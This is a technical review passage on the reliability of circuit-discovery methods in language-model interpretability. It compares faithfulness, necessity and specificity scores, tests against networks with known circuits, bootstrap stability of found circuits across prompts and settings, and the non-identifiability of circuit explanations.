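A high ratio shows that a circuit can produce the behaviour when the rest of the network gets corrupted activations, but not that the intact model needs the circuit. To measure necessity, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also patch the circuit itself and divide the damage by the damage from patching every head. To measure specificity, they subtract the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks.

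The comparison covers rankings of attention heads on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each score below is an average over circuit sizes, weighted towards small circuits, and the maximum score is 1.

| Ranking | Faithfulness | Necessity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
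| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The top three are almost tied on faithfulness, but MAttr is clearly behind on the other two measures. It probably does better on faithfulness because its training, like the faithfulness test, patches everything except the circuit. Exact patching of single heads did nearly as well as JuntaLearner, so scoring heads in sets helped little on average. JuntaLearner's main advantage was speed on the largest model, where training took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97.

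Measuring specificity revealed a problem that the ratio can't detect. On Qwen3, integrated gradients matched the best methods on necessity in four of five tasks, but its specificity was negative in three. The method selected many of the same heads for every task, so removing those chosen for one task did more harm, on average, to the other tasks than to that task.

### Networks with a known circuit

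None of these tests compares a circuit with one known to be correct. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a large trained network. Researchers therefore build networks whose circuits they know, for example by compiling programs into transformers with Tracr. InterpBench is a collection of more realistic networks. They are new transformers trained to do the same computations as Tracr's, using the same circuits, but with weights more like those of ordinary models. This training doesn't always work, and in the 2026 paper only 8 of 30 candidate cases passed the check.

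Even a network built to run a known algorithm can have more than one correct circuit, depending on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues studied a Tracr network that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each letter, which is the same in every prompt. Zero ablation removes this information, so the edge belongs to the circuit, but substituting activations from another prompt preserves it, so by that test the edge is unnecessary. An earlier study had scored three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although all three used the other type of ablation, and they seemed to make mistakes. When scored against the circuit for the ablation they used, all three recovered it perfectly.

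MIB includes one InterpBench-style network trained on the name task. Mueller and colleagues measured how often an edge from the known circuit outranked one from outside it, where 0.5 is chance. The table compares this with the CMD of the same methods on the name task in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | CMD in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
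| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact edge patching did best in GPT-2 small but worse than chance on the known circuit. Attribution patching with mean ablation came close to the top on the known circuit but did poorly in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have suffered because it ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples. The two scores also measure different things, since a set of edges can reproduce a behaviour without being the set the builders intended. The comparison includes only one built network, so it is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to expect the best method on a built network to be the best on a trained one.

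The Tracr network for counting "x" uses only one attention head and one MLP, whereas GPT-2 small has far more working parts, including suppressing heads and backup heads. A method that patches one edge at a time can therefore score perfectly on the Tracr network and still miss the backup heads in GPT-2 small. InterpBench networks have more realistic weights, but their training pushes them towards a circuit chosen in advance, so they probably contain less redundancy than ordinary models.

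If the known answer and the method use the same kind of ablation, a failure on a built network is more informative than a success, because it shows that the method can fail even in an easy case. A success shows that the method works when a small, distinct circuit exists, but researchers are still trying to find out whether large trained networks contain such circuits. In Shi and colleagues' results, the Tracr circuits passed every strict test and neither GPT-2 circuit passed any, so a success on a built network may not carry over to a trained one.

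Makou and colleagues used a check that falls between the two. They trained small transformers to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and their circuit search then found different circuits for the two rules. Because the models learned their own solutions, they provide better evidence about trained models than a compiled program would. But they were small, and the check shows that the search can tell two mechanisms apart without showing that it finds every edge of either.

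### Randomised networks

A search method might also find a convincing circuit in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods are prone to such false positives, which they call "dead salmon" artifacts, after a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis seemed to detect activity in a dead fish. The equivalent check for a circuit is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and repeat the whole study. The comparisons with random circuits above, by contrast, leave the trained network unchanged.

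The faithfulness ratio alone could easily miss the problem, because it compares a circuit only with its own network. Suppose a random network has a logit difference of 0.03 on clean prompts and 0.01 with everything ablated. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.028 scores 0.018/0.02 = 0.9, higher than the 0.85 of the first circuit in the invented example above. The circuit may faithfully reproduce the random network's computation, but that network can't do the task. MIB avoids the most obvious version of this mistake by using only models with at least 75% accuracy on a task.

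It is more useful to compare how large a circuit the trained network and its randomised copies need to reach the same ratio. If the trained network needs 1% of its edges to reach a ratio of 0.9 and the copies need 50%, then training has concentrated the behaviour in a small part of the network. If the copies also need only 1%, the circuit's small size is not evidence of a learned mechanism. Passing this check would not show that the search had picked the right 1%.

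## Whether the same components are found when a study is repeated

A circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still differ from the one a second study would find. To measure how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They used the name task, the greater-than task and subject-verb agreement, in which the model chooses between singular and plural verbs.

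### How much one edge's score varies

One study first computed exact patching scores for every edge of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. When the study instead estimated the scores from gradients, using attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The gradient estimates therefore add noise to scores that already depend heavily on the prompt.

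An edge may matter more for some prompts than for others, so variation between prompts isn't necessarily an error. Averaging over more prompts reduces its effect on the ranking. Suppose two edges have average scores of 1.0 and 0.9, and their scores vary independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. A study with 50 prompts would rank them in the wrong order about 16% of the time, and a study with 1,000 prompts almost never would. If gradient estimates double the standard deviation, the study needs four times as many prompts to be equally reliable. The ranking is least reliable where many edges have nearly equal scores. If the cut-off falls among them, small changes in the scores produce a different circuit.

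### Repeating the search with other prompts

Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index. For two circuits of 100 edges each, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72 edges, and 0.8 means they share about 89.

They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap samples of the original prompts, on new datasets of the same kind, and on paraphrased prompts. They didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the last two columns of the table below show averages over only the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover. Circuit error is how often the circuit and the full model disagree.

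| Change | Overlap, all results | Overlap, same five combinations | Circuit error, same five combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The bootstrap results probably look so much worse than the results with new datasets because the experiments differed in some way besides the resampling, perhaps because the bootstrap used fewer prompts. In theory, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. Yet on the name task, the circuits from Llama 3.2 1B disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment and on 15% with new datasets, a large gap for resampling alone to explain. Méloux and colleagues suggest instead that sampling noise changes the specific edges while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the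 prompts, but new datasets contain sampling noise too.

Some of the circuits may also have been tiny. In a separate test of the method's settings, the instruction-trained Llama's circuits for the name task had only 3 to 12 edges, and most had an error of 0.69, the same as the model's average in the bootstrap experiment. Replacing one edge in a circuit of six lowers the index to 0.71. More importantly, a circuit that disagrees with the model on two-thirds of prompts is a poor one, and its instability is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

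GPT-2 small was more stable than the two Llama models. Its bootstrap overlap on the name task was 0.67, compared with 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models, and its agreement circuit was identical in every sample.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also tried seven combinations of settings on the instruction-trained Llama. For the greater-than task, they changed one search to combine the scores by their median instead of their sum, and to use corrupted activations instead of average ones. This cut the overlap with the original circuit to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.19.

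Changing only the type of activation gave an overlap of 0.571. The sizes of the circuits imply that all 16 edges of the new circuit were in the original one, so the overlap was below 1 only because the new circuit was smaller. The index alone doesn't show whether a circuit is a smaller version of the original or a partly different one.

In GPT-2 small, they varied many settings together and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, far fewer than random circuits of similar size would have covered. The searches therefore agreed on which part of the network to look at. But only four edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. (A figure caption gives seven, but the list of frequencies shows four.)

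Settings also matter outside language models. *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) studied a transformer that writes formulas to fit data. Its circuit for producing a logarithm had between 47 and 84 components, depending on the type of patching and the measure of success. Even if the largest circuit contained all of the smallest, their overlap would be only 0.56.

### A proposed minimum

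Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their own eight bootstrap results, for GPT-2 small's agreement circuit, reaches that minimum, and the next highest is 0.69.

A single threshold is a crude test because it's harder for small circuits to reach and it penalises differences in size. It also counts every edge equally, which Méloux and colleagues list as a limitation. A circuit could keep the same few strong edges in every sample and still score badly because its weakest edges kept changing. Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores only in GPT-2 small, on the name and greater-than tasks, so the evidence that exact effects vary this much in other models is indirect. Their circuit searches all used attribution patching or its variants.

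### Conductance scores

Wu and colleagues tried to make the scores themselves less noisy. The version of integrated gradients that circuit searches commonly use moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in equal steps. It averages an edge's gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the total change in the edge's activation. Every step therefore gets equal weight, even if nearly all the change in the activation happens in one of them. Conductance multiplies each gradient by the change in that step:

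integrated gradients = (total change in activation) × (average gradient)

conductance = Σₖ (gradient in step k) × (change in activation in step k)

In this invented example, the output is the sum of two separate branches, and the input moves in two steps:

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activation in each step | 0.8, then 0.2 | 0.5, then 0.5 |
| Gradient in each step | 1, then 6 | 3, then 3 |
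| Exact patching effect | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.5 | 3 |
| Conductance | 2 | 3 |

Integrated gradients ranks the branches in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always gets the order right when the output is a sum of separate branches. With small enough steps, the products that conductance sums add up to the branch's actual effect on the output, which patching also measures.

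In a transformer, later layers process the sum of earlier outputs, so the branches interact and the guarantee no longer holds. In the AND network, conductance assigns each component ½, which is half the effect of removing it.

Wu and colleagues tested conductance on three tasks in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. For each test, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits overlapped about as much as those found with integrated gradients, or more, and were about equally faithful. This result is more modest than the abstract's claim that conductance can "substantially lessen" the variance.

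### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Sampling noise can't easily explain this, because it would have reduced the overlap within the groups too. Circuits also depended on the template in the other two tasks and in Pythia 160M.

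This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. But they averaged each edge's score over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between individual prompts. If a dataset mixes templates, the circuit may combine several templates' circuits, and it can stay similar as long as the mix of templates does.

Because nobody can test every wording of a task, Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, and that editing a known circuit may have unexpected effects on new wordings. In one example, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. They suggest using the overlap between template circuits as a rough guide to how far to trust an edit.

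Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse training would make a model use one circuit for all templates. They studied transformers that Gao and colleagues had trained to write code with many weights fixed at zero, which made the models' circuits smaller. They examined how these models chose between single and double quotation marks and between "else" and "elif". The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but overlap between the two tasks rose too, to about the same level as the overlap between the quotation-mark templates. Overlap may have risen because the models had fewer parts to work with and used each for more purposes.

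### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit can match the model well on average and still have a very poor faithfulness ratio on one prompt. Wu and colleagues found that this happened even when they built a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over different prompts can't be the main cause. For one prompt, the ratio's distance from 1 was 0.27 with 31 edges, but rose to around 80 as they added more edges.

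The worst scores came mostly from prompts on which the model's behaviour was weak, so the ratio's denominator was tiny. The actual gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others.

A second reason, which Wu and colleagues found, is that the most important edges contribute much more when the behaviour is stronger, but the minor edges contribute only slightly more. Suppose the main edges contribute 0.8 on a strong prompt and 0.1 on a weak one, while the minor edges contribute 0.1 on both. A circuit containing only the main edges misses 11% of the behaviour on the strong prompt and 50% on the weak one.

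A very poor score on one prompt therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit lacks an important edge, and it needn't worry someone who wants to explain the task as a whole. It matters more to someone who wants to know why the model didn't clearly favor one answer on that prompt, because the circuit may clearly favor one.

### Different edges with the same function

Two circuits with low overlap may still compute the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. They sorted the words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran three searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

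The overlap between circuits found by repeated searches within one word-frequency band fell from 0.80 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower than the overlap within a band. This difference was statistically reliable, so an analyst could easily have concluded that the models process rare and common words differently.

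Tests of how well the circuits work mostly contradicted that conclusion. Makou and colleagues started with the edges shared by all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition, while the same number of random edges helped very little. Circuits from repeated searches also worked about equally well on one another's prompts, even though in the largest model only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three searches.

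These tests can detect a real difference. Makou and colleagues had trained six small transformers to use separate components for two rules, copying and recalling memorised answers. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

However, the circuits for different bands weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92% of the answers right on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands got only 72% right on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others.

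They also replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band. In every model but the smallest, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, just as it did when both prompts came from the same band. But they made the replacement in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream may already hold the answer, so the test shows little about how the model found it.

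On subject-verb agreement, the edges specific to one band again transferred well, at 94% to 99%, but the rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger.

It isn't clear whether Wu and colleagues' template circuits also share a function. Their near-zero overlap is lower than the 0.21 that Makou and colleagues found for two rules known to be separate, but the studies used different search methods and circuit sizes. The edit that encouraged the wrong verb suggests that at least some of the differences are real. Running each template's circuit on the other templates' prompts would test for a shared function much better than comparing edges does.

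High overlap can also mislead, because the same head can carry different signals for different templates. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Makou and colleagues, found this in the name task.

### Circuit stability and generalisation

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats changes in a model's circuit as a possible sign that the model hasn't learned a general method. Sun scores every edge on each version of a task and measures the rank correlation between the scores for different versions. This avoids choosing a cut-off, but it gives the ranks of thousands of unimportant edges as much weight as those of the important ones.

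In the main experiment, Gemma 2 2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, giving 64 combinations of lengths. At a correlation cut-off of 0.6, these fell into about five groups. Sums with a longer first number were in a different group from sums with a longer second number, although the order does not change the answer. The model's accuracy also differed with the order, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

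A change in circuit can be a bad sign or an appropriate response to a different input. Adding brackets to a logical expression that contains only "not" shouldn't change its value, but the model phi-1.5 used a different circuit for expressions with brackets, and its performance fell by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change its value, so a good model should process it differently. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits for these expressions, and its performance was much more stable.

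These results show that circuits and accuracy change together, but not which causes which. Edge scores measure changes in performance, so they may be noisier where the model performs badly. Failures could then lower the correlation, rather than result from a change in circuits.

Sun also found that asking Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to reason step by step about sports questions raised both their accuracy and their circuit stability. But the groups of questions were random, so the correlation mostly measured sampling noise, as Sun partly acknowledges.

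Sun deliberately counts two different circuits for the same algorithm as instability, because a model with duplicate mechanisms is more complex and should generalise less well. Makou and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about this, since the circuits they found shared few edges but mostly worked on one another's prompts.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More data reduces sampling noise, but it can't settle every disagreement. In the earlier OR network, a circuit containing only *a* and a circuit containing only *b* each reproduce the full output, so more prompts can't determine which is the correct circuit. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data can't determine it.

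*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that each got every answer right on their own.

They then tried to explain each circuit as a series of logic gates. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which require different intermediate steps. On average, each circuit had 536 interpretations consistent with its neurons' activations.

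Starting from a proposed algorithm didn't lead to a single explanation. Researchers changed an intermediate step of the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of matching their steps to neurons.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, 3,209 valid circuits were found in the last few layers alone.

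These counts overstate the number of substantially different explanations. Adding a useless edge to a valid circuit can produce another valid circuit, so many of the 85 are probably variations on a few. The test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to give the right answers by itself. A stricter test, for completeness, would reject both one-component circuits in the OR network. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that correctly predicts the effects of interventions may be good enough for many purposes.

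Sampling noise and non-identifiability need different tests. If overlap rises towards 1 as a researcher adds prompts, the instability was mostly noise. But this wouldn't show that the circuit is unique, because with enough data, a search with fixed settings will return the same circuit every time, even if several others would pass the same tests. The researcher has to look for those separately, for example by changing the settings or by excluding some of the first circuit's edges and searching again. Méloux and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction and say that the instability they measured doesn't prove non-identifiability.

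### Checkpoints, model sizes and training runs

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each of 154 checkpoints, and for each of four tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on that task.

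The same types of head appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Heads that copy the right name, for example, appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, around the time the models learned the name task. Individual heads sometimes lost their role later and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A claim that a model uses name-copying heads is therefore more likely to still hold after further training than a claim about a particular head.

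A type of head can also have opposite effects in different models. Heads that suppress repeated names lower the score of the right answer in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues found that these heads help in Pythia, because they mostly suppress the wrong name.

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had larger circuits, which usually changed less during training, although some changed considerably even at a late stage. Makou and colleagues found that repeated searches agreed less in larger models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Tigges and colleagues compared the same model at different points in training, while Makou and colleagues searched a finished model again with new prompts.

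Checkpoints from one training run share a starting point, so they can't show what would happen if someone trained the model again. Some evidence comes from Makou and colleagues, who trained ten small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Seven learned both copying and recall, and in six of those, copying depended on the attention heads after the first layer while recall depended on the MLPs. This broad split usually recurred, which agrees with the retraining study in the first section, where the same type of head recurred in different places.

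### Bootstrapped circuits and bootstrapped kernel weights

When Rätsch and colleagues bootstrapped the kernel weights of their DNA classifier, they retrained it on each bootstrap sample, so their test measured how much the predictor depended on the training data. In a bootstrap of a circuit search, the network stays fixed, so any variation comes from the prompts and the method. This instability is often easier to reduce, because generating thousands more name sentences is easier than collecting thousands more brain scans.

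Rätsch and colleagues also counted how often each weight recurred. Counting edges this way is more useful than averaging their overlap, because it shows which edges an analyst can rely on. But a strict threshold on the count can exclude edges that substitute for one another, just as stability selection can discard both copies of a duplicated feature. In the largest Pythia model that Makou and colleagues studied, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, while those that appeared in at least three recovered nearly all of it.

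As with kernel weights, a bootstrap can't reveal an error that occurs in every sample. If attribution patching underestimates a head's importance on every prompt because the head's attention is saturated, every resampled circuit may omit it, and the circuits could still overlap perfectly.
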